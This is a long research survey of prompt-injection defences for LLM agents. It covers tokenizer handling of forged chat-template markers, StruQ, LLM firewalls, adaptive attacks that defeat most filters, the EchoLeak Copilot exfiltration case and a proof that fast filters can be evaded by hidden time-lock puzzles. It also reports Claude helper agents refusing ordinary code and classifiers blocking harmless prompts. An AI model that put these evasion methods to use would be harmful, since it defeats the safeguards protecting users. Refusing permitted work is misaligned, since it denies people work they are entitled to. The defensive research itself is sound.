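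Turning the option on leaves a smaller vulnerability than the original one. Zhan and colleagues used only the markers that the option misses to forge a second tool result instead of a system message. On the four models they tested, the reserved tokens raised this attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system message. The option is therefore worth turning on, but it doesn't fully protect tool results.

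### Encoding text according to its source

Zhan and colleagues describe a safer encoder, which handles trusted and untrusted text separately:

1. The server divides the prompt into the parts that the template and the developer wrote and the part that came from outside, such as a tool result.
2. It encodes the trusted parts normally, so real markers become reserved tokens.
3. It encodes the outside text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the step that searches for markers. Every other step stays the same.
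4. It joins the resulting lists of tokens and sends them to the model.

The server must not decode the joined tokens to text and encode them again, because the characters haven't changed and the ordinary tokenizer would encode the forged markers as reserved tokens. For the same reason, a harness can't provide this protection by cleaning a string, so it has to happen during tokenization.

Calling the innermost part of the tokenizer directly avoids the search for markers, but it also skips other steps. As a result, it drops spaces at the start of text, loses some accents and deletes emoji. It handles the markers themselves correctly, and those are the strings a developer would naturally test it with. As with NanoClaw's hook, the software reports no error, so a sound test has to include ordinary text in several languages as well as markers.

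A few tokenizers need an extra step. In Kimi-K2's, the numbers for five tool markers fall within the range used for ordinary tokens, so the encoder could produce one of them even without the search. For such models, the researchers' encoder excludes the reserved numbers and encodes the text in as few of the remaining tokens as possible.

The method keeps every character of a tool result and changes the tokens only when the result contains a marker. In 545 normal tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, it changed no tokens on any of the three models checked. Agents completed 69.0% of their tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was too small to rule out a moderate drop in task completion, but a drop seems unlikely because the tokens are identical in nearly all text. When a page quotes a marker, as an article on chat templates might,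 the model receives different tokens but can still read the text.

Yang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same design, which they call nameless tokenization because no text can name a reserved token. They tested 16,415 copies of markers with alterations such as changes to case, spacing and Unicode form. With no defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the standard option and none with their encoder. The encoder's design guarantees the same result for any other text. Filters that deleted or replaced the listed markers also blocked all 16,415 copies, but they don't guarantee this for other text.

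llama.cpp has part of this defence in its template software, which can record whether each piece of the finished prompt came from the template or from a message. The program that runs the model can then decide whether to look for markers in each piece. The feature has some side effects. A few templates build a marker by inserting the name of the speaker's role, and such a marker stops working because part of it counts as outside text. A developer also has to turn the feature on.

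Source-based encoding depends on knowing which text came from outside. If a harness pastes a web page into the user's message and sends the two as one string, the server can't separate them. But it can safely encode the whole message as ordinary text, since users don't need to write reserved tokens either.

### Text that only looks like a marker

An attacker can still imitate a turn in ordinary text when reserved tokens are kept out of tool results. Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred alternatives for each of four models. The best of them succeeded in 70.4% to 92.2% of direct-harm cases despite the defence, compared with 72.0% to 98.0% for the best attack without it. The encoder therefore guarantees that tool results contain no reserved tokens, but gives only a weak guarantee about how the model behaves. It stops the obvious attack, which is to copy the template from the model's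 public files, but not an attacker willing to test many variants on a copy of the model.

Yang and colleagues gave five models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive, and hid in the text an instruction to print a code. Without any marker, the models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time. When it came after a forged user turn, they followed it 99.9% of the time if the turn's markers were reserved tokens and 92.8% if the same markers were ordinary text. By this count, the markers' appearance added 30.4 percentage points and the reserved tokens only another 7.1.

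Much of the disagreement with the other study probably comes from a ceiling effect. On four of the five models, the attack with ordinary text already worked at least 98% of the time, so reserved tokens could add almost nothing. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so it offers a check on this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, reserved tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on that model. They then added a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore instructions inside it. With the warning, the instruction without markers worked only 4.1% of the time. The forged turn still worked 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50.0% without them, a difference of 48 points, which is close to what Zhan and colleagues found. The encoder seems to matter most when the model already has another protection that forged reserved tokens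 would defeat.

Defenders can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In the basic test, turning a forged system message into ordinary text raised its average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the instruction was then part of the user's own turn, where the models were more likely to follow it.

Deleting the markers also has mixed results. It cut the rate for the forged user turn to 74.6%, lower than with the encoder, presumably because no visible boundary remained. Against a forged tool result, deletion made almost no difference (34.0%, compared with 33.1% with no defence), while the encoder cut the rate to 7.4%. Replacing the markers with a placeholder raised the rate for the forged tool result to 64.4%, mostly because Ministral-3-8B went from 0% to 76.7%. A placeholder is the safer choice for a trigger string, but with conversation markers a developer should test the effect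 on the model they use.

Deleting markers or replacing them with placeholders also destroys information that an agent may need. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, find, count or redact the markers in a technical log, as an agent that debugs other agents might need to do. The models answered correctly 59.9% of the time with the encoder, 2.2% after deletion and 8.5% with no defence. The score with no defence was low partly because a model that copies a reserved token may end its own reply.

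A harness can handle some imitation markers that use no reserved tokens. *enclawed* (2026) describes protections for personal assistants, including a filter for role labels written in ordinary words. If a line in outside text starts with "system", "user", "assistant", "tool" or "function" and a colon, the filter adds a visible label before it to mark it as quoted content. The filter keeps the original words, so an interview transcript remains readable. It also inserts an invisible character before any line that would otherwise close a quoted block, but a harness that removes invisible characters afterwards would undo this protection.

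*enclawed* does not claim complete protection, and the list of labels covers only a few English words. Plain labels are still a risk on some models. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the plain-text attack, which used such labels, succeeded about half the time on Llama-3.1 and almost never on GLM-4.5.

### StruQ: filtering and training together

One remedy for a model that responds to anything resembling a turn is to train it not to. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines such training with a filter. The system takes the developer's instruction and the outside data as separate inputs. A program called the front end puts them into a fixed format, with reserved tokens marking the instruction, the data and the place for the reply. Before that, it deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating until nothing changes, for the reason given in the discussion of invisible characters.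 It also deletes double hash signs, which the researchers found to be a fairly good substitute for one of the markers.

They then trained two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to follow only the instruction part. About half of the training examples were normal. In the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, if the example had any, sometimes after a made-up reply and imitation markers. The correct answer always responded only to the real instruction, so these examples teach the model that an instruction's position matters.

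| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reply with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake reply with close imitations of the markers | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Instructions that another AI adapts to the task | 97% | **9%** | 100% | **36%** |
| Text optimised using the model's internals | 97% | **58%** | 99% | **56%** |

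The second row shows that training adds protection against close imitations. The filter misses most of them, but they almost never worked on the trained models. The last two rows show where the training stops helping. The quality of the models' normal answers stayed the same for Llama and fell slightly for Mistral, from 80.0% to 78.7% on a test that compares answers with those of a reference model.

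StruQ's figures come from short tasks with one instruction and one piece of data, in which the attacker wanted the model to print a single word. An agent that reads twenty tool results and can send email is harder to defend, and both models tested are now small and old. The general approach has lasted better than those models, and Chen and colleagues describe OpenAI's ranking of system messages, user messages and tool results as a generalisation of it.

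Training can make the encoder unnecessary. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with a later method, ASIDE, that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. Forged markers almost never worked on it, with or without the encoder. However, its accuracy on normal tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version without that training. An encoder adds almost no overhead and works with an existing model, whereas StruQ and ASIDE require retraining the model.

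### What customers of hosted models can control

A customer who uses a model through a company's API can't turn on `split_special_tokens`, install a different encoder or see which tokens the model received, because the company's server does the tokenizing. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues studied only models that people run themselves.

A provider can choose how its tokenizer handles a marker in a customer's text. OpenAI's tokenizer software, tiktoken, reports an error by default, but a developer can set it to encode the marker as ordinary text or as a reserved token, according to a comment in the code of MaxText, a toolkit for training models. Ordinary text is the best choice for an agent. A reserved token would let a stranger forge a turn, and if an error made the provider reject the whole request, anyone could stop an agent by putting a marker on a web page, much as people did with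 Claude's refusal test string.

Even when a model is open, outsiders also can't see how a hosted service tokenizes its input. Zhan and colleagues point this out about the service Chang and colleagues used to test a Qwen3 model. Customers can ask the company how it encodes markers in tool results. The token counts that most APIs report may also help, since a marker that counts as six tokens is probably encoded as ordinary text.

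Customers control where they put outside text. Anthropic tells them to put it only in tool results, where Claude is more sceptical of instructions, and never in the system prompt or plain user text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing it through user messages and warns against putting it in developer messages, which take precedence over the user's. A harness that builds its system prompt from a downloaded file or a page title gives a stranger's text the highest priority even if it contains no forged marker, and no tokenizer can prevent this.

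Customers can also search tool results for markers before sending them. For an open model, this works well against exact copies because anyone can read the complete list in the model's files, including the tool markers that the standard option misses. The makers of closed models don't publish their templates, so a customer can list only the markers of other models. That list may still help, because Chang and colleagues found that text wrapped in one model's template could work on other models, including closed ones, and worked better when the two templates were more alike. The customer has to weigh the benefit of filtering against the damage to pages that quote a marker for a good reason, such as documentation for the models in this section.

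## Detectors for instructions written in ordinary language

An attacker can misdirect an agent in ordinary language, without a trigger string or a copied marker. In the summarise-and-email job, a polite request on the web page for a copy of the summary may be enough. Some developers search for such requests using a list of forbidden phrases. Others have a language model read each tool result and block, delete or rewrite whatever looks like an attack. The models catch far more than the lists, but in published tests, attackers who could keep revising their text got past all of them at least some of the time.

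### Why a list of phrases runs out

If an attacker's ten-word instruction has three usable options for each word, it can be written in 3^10, or 59,049, ways without changing the word order or the language. A search pattern can match many wordings at once, but one loose enough to match most of them would also match ordinary office mail, in which people often ask each other to send things.

A longer phrase list would not solve this, because wording alone doesn't settle whether a sentence is an attack, and a list takes no account of who wrote the text or what the user asked for. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines outside text as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the commands on that page are what the user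 wants, but the same commands in a customer's complaint would be an attack.

A language model can detect these instructions better than a string filter can. The simplest detector is a classifier, a small model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores how likely each text is to contain an injection, and the harness blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Because the score doesn't depend on exact characters, a classifier can catch wordings not in its training data. A larger model can also take the user's request into account and rewrite a tool result instead of blocking it.

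### Two firewalls around a tool

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested a pair of such models in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They call the models firewalls, after the systems that check traffic entering and leaving a computer network.

The first, the Minimizer, filters the data that the agent wants to send to a tool. It uses the user's task and the tool's description to remove private details that the tool doesn't need. If a planted instruction makes the agent add the user's bank details to an email, the Minimizer should remove them. The second, the Sanitizer, rewrites the tool's result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent receives only the rewritten version. Developers can add both without retraining the agent's model.

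The main test used AgentDojo, the collection of whole tasks that also served in the studies of forged markers. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
| AgentDojo's injection detector | 41.49 | 21.14 | 7.95 |
| Minimizer | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09 | 69.15 | **0.00** |
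| Both firewalls | 58.41 | 58.59 | **0.00** |

The Sanitizer did better alone than with the Minimizer, which sometimes removed details that the task needed. But the Sanitizer writes out every tool result again, so the system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as it did with no defence.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks in their summary, which slightly overstates their results. The Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 56.09% to zero on τ-bench, a set of long conversational tasks. But 0.30% of attacks still succeeded on InjecAgent, and the rate on Agent Security Bench fell from 68.75% to 16.33%. The researchers attribute the last figure to the benchmark, which counts some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

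They found other faults in the benchmarks. In AgentDojo, some planted instructions overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. One scoring rule required exactly one new message in a person's inbox, so an agent that did the job and also sent a second message got no credit. After these faults were fixed, an undefended agent completed 72.19% of its tasks under attack, up from 60.87%.

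Agent Security Bench had a worse problem because it put the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

The most serious fault was that the attacks were weak. Many used fixed phrases and formats that a language model easily recognises. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore built a three-stage attack, running each stage only where the previous one had failed. The first stage used AgentDojo's standard attacks. The second used seven templates that present the instruction as harmless background information. In the third, a language model that knew how the defence worked revised the text over ten rounds.

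They ran it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks against the Sanitizer and PromptArmor, an earlier defence that uses a language model to identify suspected injections and software to delete them. The published attack success rate against PromptArmor on AgentDojo was 0.47%.

| Stage | Successful attacks on PromptArmor (%) | Successful attacks on the Sanitizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 8.0 | 0.0 |
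| Disguised as background information | 64.0 more | 12.5 more |
| Revised over ten rounds | 3.5 more | 17.5 more |
| **Total** | **75.5** | **30.0** |

PromptArmor has to recognise the planted passage before it can be deleted. The Sanitizer writes a new text, so it depends less on spotting particular words. It held up much better, but 30% of attacks still succeeded. The attacker had only ten rounds, and a more patient one would probably do better.

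### Passing on only the data the agent needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that picks out the useful parts of a tool result and drops the rest, rather than searching the result for dangerous content.

Before the tool runs, the harness prompts the language model to specify the expected data, their format and their limits. For example, a date might have to follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to be between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the model extracts only the data that fit this specification. If the agent needs a colleague's email address, it receives only the address from the contact record, so an instruction in the record's comments field never reaches it.

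This doesn't help when the agent needs the whole text, for example, to summarise a web page. For such cases the method has a second module, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module has it remove the passage that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules together on AgentDojo. Under the most effective of three standard attacks, the attack success rate fell from 26.45% to 0.53% on gpt-oss-120b and from 29.82% to 0.11% on Qwen3-32B. However, the defence also reduced the share of tasks Qwen3-32B completed without an attack from 83.51% to 45.36%. With extraction alone, the share was 63.92%, because the second module often misclassified normal data as an attack and removed it.

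This study used only a fixed set of attacks, so its results can be compared with the Sanitizer's 0% on standard attacks, but not with its 30% against the three-stage attack.

Yu and colleagues also point out that format checking cannot catch a false value in the correct format. If a user asks the agent to pay a doctor and a planted note gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the address passes the check, and the agent calls the expected tool with the attacker as the recipient.

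Zhang and colleagues measured how much this kind of gap matters. They wrote 90 cases in which an attacker tampers with the user's task instead of trying to replace it. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99 and can write anything in the evidence. The buyer can order the agent to pay the larger sum, or give false information that makes that sum look correct.

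The researchers ran such attacks on five models. One of the defences was a filter that uses a language model to remove instructions conflicting with the user's request:

| What the planted text does | Example | Attack success rate with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order | Refund $1,074.99 | 2.4 |
| Misinterprets a real figure | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 9.5 |
| States a false fact | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | **12.1** |

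Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. The filter worked well on orders but less well on false statements, which contain no order for it to remove. This difference remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect. To catch the false refund, the agent has to check the buyer's claim against the order record and know which one to believe. The user's request made this clear in each of these cases, but real users often won't specify it.

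### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Several of the defences so far looked close to perfect until somebody attacked them with their design in mind. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences this way, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Three add wording or markings to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Some are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and the rest deal with planted instructions.

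In each round of the attack, a program proposes a text, tries it on the defended system and scores how close it came to the goal. It then uses the most promising texts to produce new ones. For the tests on agents, a language model wrote the new versions, with up to 800 tries per case. The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Some defences add wording to the prompt, for example to mark off certain text or to repeat the user's request after each tool result. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks using the loop succeeded more than 95% of the time. Defences that train the model did no better. StruQ, which had almost completely stopped forged turns, failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against the later MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

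The four filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The results below come from AgentDojo, with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini:

| Filter | Tasks completed, Gemini (%) | Standard attack, Gemini (%) | Adaptive attack, Gemini (%) | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.23 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Protect AI | 39.18 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
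| PromptGuard | 72.16 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39.18 | 0 | **71** | **49** |
| Model Armor | 58.76 | 28 | 90 | 56 |

(The figures for Protect AI leave out some cases that its detector made impossible, so its 81% isn't strictly comparable with the 75% for no filter.)

PIGuard stopped every standard attack on Gemini and was the hardest to beat, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard had little effect on either attacks or task completion. The filters did slow the attacker down. On Gemini, the typical successful attack took 13 tries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one.

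The test favoured the attacker by giving the program the detector's confidence score after each try, which someone who plants text on a web page normally doesn't get. But the people in the competition produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters without knowing whether a defence was in place, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

According to Nasr and colleagues, many of the successful attack texts didn't look harmful or openly try to override the user. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless text. Using several filters in a row didn't solve the problem. The team still considers filters useful against careless attackers, which seems right, since most attackers won't make hundreds of attempts.

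Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on known attacks, so the study doesn't show how well a full-size model such as the Sanitizer would work. The three-stage attack suggests that it would do better but still fail fairly often. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already beaten eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

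The main result has held up in later tests. Nasr and colleagues presented their work at USENIX Security in 2026. In Anthropic's September 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.1, the check on tool results stopped most attempted attacks but fully protected only a few scenarios.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, a similar failure affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Microsoft had given Copilot a classifier to catch planted instructions, but researchers at Aim Security found they could get an email past the classifier by phrasing the email as an ordinary business request to the recipient. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the classifier would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions.

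The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents, without opening the email or clicking on anything. The planted text could then make Copilot put confidential data into its answer in a form that caused the employee's software to send the data to an outside server. Microsoft also limited the links and images in Copilot's answers to prevent this, but the researchers found ways past those limits too.

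Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5.

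The classifier was the first of several safeguards that had to fail for the attack to work. The email it missed would have done much less damage if Copilot had been unable to send anything to an outside server. Reddy and Gujral recommend that companies use better filters and also keep emails from outsiders separate from internal documents in the model's context. Later designs, such as *SPILLWAY* (2026), separate cleaning text from deciding what an agent may act on.

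### A proof about filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can work, however well designed.

The proof concerns a filter that inspects a prompt before a model answers it. It makes several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter.
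- The filter has to accept nearly all harmless prompts, and there are many different harmless prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can set quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long calculation.

In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver has to work out

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret prime numbers, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver has to square r, square the result, and so on, t times. Using more computers doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The person who set the puzzle knows the two primes, which give a shortcut to the answer.

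An attacker can use the answer to the puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. If t is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. Without the answer, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

This requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues constructed such a model in theory and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before somebody exploited them. The warning is fair, but the theorem doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way, or that filters fail against ordinary sentences like the one in EchoLeak. It also doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

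The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues also have results for stronger filters, but these require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish a key for the attacker to use. Another result covers filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it, as long as the edits are mild enough for a hidden message to survive. A filter that rewrites the whole text, as the Sanitizer does, may well destroy the message.

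The theorem means that no company can promise its fast filter will protect every possible model from every possible prompt. For a developer choosing a filter today, the adaptive tests are much more informative.

### How misses add up

Even a good filter will eventually miss something if attackers try often enough. If the filter misses a share p of all attacks and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

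P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a filter that stops 95% of attempts, p is 0.05. The probability that it stops all of 20 attempts is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the probability that at least one gets through is 64%. Better filters push the problem further away:

| Share of attempts the filter stops | At least one of 20 gets through | At least one of 200 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | **64%** | More than 99.9% |
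| 99% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% |

False alarms accumulate in the same way when an agent reads many harmless pages.

An attack that gets past the filter may still fail, because the model may ignore it. Suppose the filter misses 5% of planted instructions and the model follows 5% of those. The success rate per attempt is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to about 5%. These estimates are probably too low, because the filter and the model tend to fail on the same texts. If a planted instruction resembles normal business closely enough to pass the filter, the model is likely to treat it as normal business too.

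The attempts are rarely independent either. If an attacker sends the same text 20 times, most filters will give the same verdict each time, so the 20 copies count as little more than one attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds than the formula suggests. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, test agents against an attacking model that reads each response and changes its approach. It succeeds on its first turn 0% to 1% of the time. A test with one attempt per case would therefore rate these agents as almost immune, even if later turns succeeded.

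The formula also fails when some tasks are harder to attack than others. In Anthropic's test with the check on tool results, the attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, and 12.80% of all tries succeeded. If each try had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario, but in four scenarios every try failed. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the average rate didn't describe either the hard or the easy ones well.

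People working together can cover the gaps in each other's approaches. The participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition collectively beat all 29 combinations of tasks, models and defences. The researchers' search program beat 69% of them, and the best participant who attempted all 29 beat 75%. A developer whose system is open to the public should plan for the collective figure, because once one person finds a text that works against a popular filter, others can copy it until the supplier updates the filter.

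### Six thousand failed emails

Recent models are much better at ignoring planted instructions, even without a filter. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw agent on Claude Opus 4.6, gave it a file of secrets and invited readers of the forum Hacker News to extract the contents by email. The agent's prompt included about fifteen lines of security rules, such as never revealing the file or running commands in response to an email. The agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, and none worked (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). By June there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a leak (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

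The prompt alone can't explain this, since adding similar wording barely helped the older models in the adaptive tests. Irarrázaval thinks the choice of model was probably the reason, and he would like to repeat the experiment with weaker models.

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that checks the agent's actions, one of several in the study, and it allowed no unsafe action in 240 attacks. They calculated a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 1.58%. The same calculation for 6,000 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.064%, which would mean about four leaks in the next 6,000 emails.

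This calculation wrongly treats the emails as independent and as typical of future attacks. Most people made one-off attempts instead of building up a conversation with the agent. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to dismiss emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. An assistant with a mostly genuine inbox would have less reason to be suspicious.

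The task was also unusually easy to defend. The agent never had a good reason to reveal the file, so it could refuse every request for it. An agent that pays bills or issues refunds has to act on some of the requests it reads, so it would be useless if it refused them all.

The companies' own figures are similar. Single attempts with known attacks almost never worked against Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's adaptive attacker often succeeded on coding tasks by way of an older model. OpenAI reports that attacks hidden in content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

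Willison believes that the companies' training is making these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed even though 6,000 emails failed.

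## Harmless text caught by input filters

In April 2026, some Claude Code subscribers found that names connected with two other agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, could stop their work or cost them money if the names appeared in a project's history. The subscribers hadn't typed them into Claude Code.

### The "HERMES.md" and "OpenClaw" reports

A Claude subscription has a flat monthly fee and a usage limit, beyond which subscribers can pay for "extra usage". Anthropic had not priced its subscriptions for harnesses such as OpenClaw, which can run day and night. According to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), Anthropic barred outside harnesses from subscriptions on 4 April because they strained its infrastructure. It then needed a way to recognise their requests.

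On 25 April a user called sasha-id reported on GitHub that Claude Code had charged $200.98 in extra usage while 86% of the plan's weekly allowance was still unused. The cause was a commit message, the note a programmer saves with each change. Arthur's *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* describes sasha-id's test, in which a request to "say hello" failed with an error about extra usage when a recent commit message contained "HERMES.md". The same request worked when the message contained "hermes.md", "HERMES.txt" or "AGENTS.md" instead. It also worked when the project contained a HERMES.md file but the commit message didn't mention it.

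Anthropic acknowledged this bug. Everything-PR's *What Anthropic Said, Didn't, and What's Still Open* reports that an Anthropic engineer traced it to the detection of outside harnesses and to the way Claude Code copies a project's status into the system prompt. Customer support at first refused compensation, but Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as trq_, then promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription.

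The OpenClaw reports followed on 30 April, when the developer Theo Browne posted about a similar problem. One Hacker News user described creating a new project whose only commit message was a piece of data labelled as OpenClaw metadata. When the user sent Claude Code the word "hi", the user was disconnected at once and the session's usage jumped to 100%. A second user got only an error about extra usage, a third was charged $0.20 for the single prompt, and others saw nothing unusual.

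| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "HERMES.md" in a commit message moved requests to extra usage | **Reproduced**, with variants that isolate the string, and acknowledged by Anthropic |
| OpenClaw's metadata label in a commit message had a similar effect | **Partly reproduced**: three users saw three different effects, and others saw none |
| Any mention of "OpenClaw" was enough | Doubtful: one user had managed an OpenClaw installation with Claude Code for weeks without trouble |
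| A link to OpenClaw's website ended a chat and used up the limit | One report, from a user who thought it could be a coincidence |
| The check was a simple text search, a language model or an experiment on some accounts | Guesses |

Two of the three effects may have had the same cause. If Claude Code moved the request to extra usage, a user with money in that account would pay, while a user without any would get an error. This doesn't explain the jump to 100%. Some users who reported that nothing happened may also have been charged, since the user who paid $0.20 didn't notice until checking the balance.

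Some users also suspected censorship because Claude said it had never heard of OpenClaw. A simpler explanation is that the project didn't take that name until late January, after the training cutoff of the models in use.

Anthropic said it had fixed the HERMES.md bug but, according to Everything-PR, never described the fix. It may have stopped searching for the names, or only narrowed the search. It does not seem to have explained the OpenClaw reports. The policy behind the search also changed. In May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic said it would again allow outside harnesses on subscriptions, with a separate monthly credit. In June, according to 字母榜, it paused that plan two hours after announcing that it had taken effect.

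### Using a name and mentioning it

OpenClaw includes its metadata label in the requests it sends, and a programmer might write about the same label in a commit message. Philosophers would say that OpenClaw uses the label, while the programmer mentions it. The characters are the same in both cases, so no text search can distinguish them without information about where the text came from.

Claude Code had this information when it added the project's status to the prompt, and Anthropic could have excluded the status from the search. Arthur thinks the search ran later, on the assembled request, where the commit message was no longer distinguished from the other text.

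Anthropic could also have checked which program sent the request instead of searching its text. Some commenters suggested that Claude Code sign its requests with a key that other programs could not easily copy. A determined person might still extract the key, but no commit message could trigger this check by accident.

Agents often have good reasons to read dangerous strings, for example in security advisories, test files and documentation. One commenter worried that projects opposed to AI could put a name that triggers a filter in their documentation to use up the quota of anyone who opened the project in Claude Code. An outsider who can cause false positives at will can use them to attack the agent, as with the refusal test string.

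Arthur also discusses a case from 16 April, in which a user reported that Claude Code was adding a reminder about malware to every file it read. The reminder included an instruction to consider whether the file was malware, but the instruction to refuse to improve the code was unconditional. Helper agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on an ordinary server program about half the time. Claude Code added the reminder regardless of a file's contents, so no string matching was involved, although Arthur treats the case as another example of it. The helper agents read a rule meant for malware as applying to all code. At about 400 tokens per file, the reminder also added 20,000 to 40,000 tokens to a session with 50 to 100 file reads.

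### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

A trained classifier considers the whole text, so it can in principle tell a question about a disease from a plan to spread one. It still needs a threshold for what to flag, and Anthropic chose a very cautious one in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that passed requests on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers look for misuse by the user rather than instructions planted by someone else, but they show how a trained classifier treats harmless text.

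Anthropic warned at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. Users began complaining almost immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports that an immunologist found the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk, and that another user couldn't get help with a security architect's résumé. Mike Famulare, who models diseases, reported that Claude Code switched models at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and the context contained no project files or tool results. Claude Code sends its own instructions with each request, so it's unclear from his report whether the greeting caused the switch.

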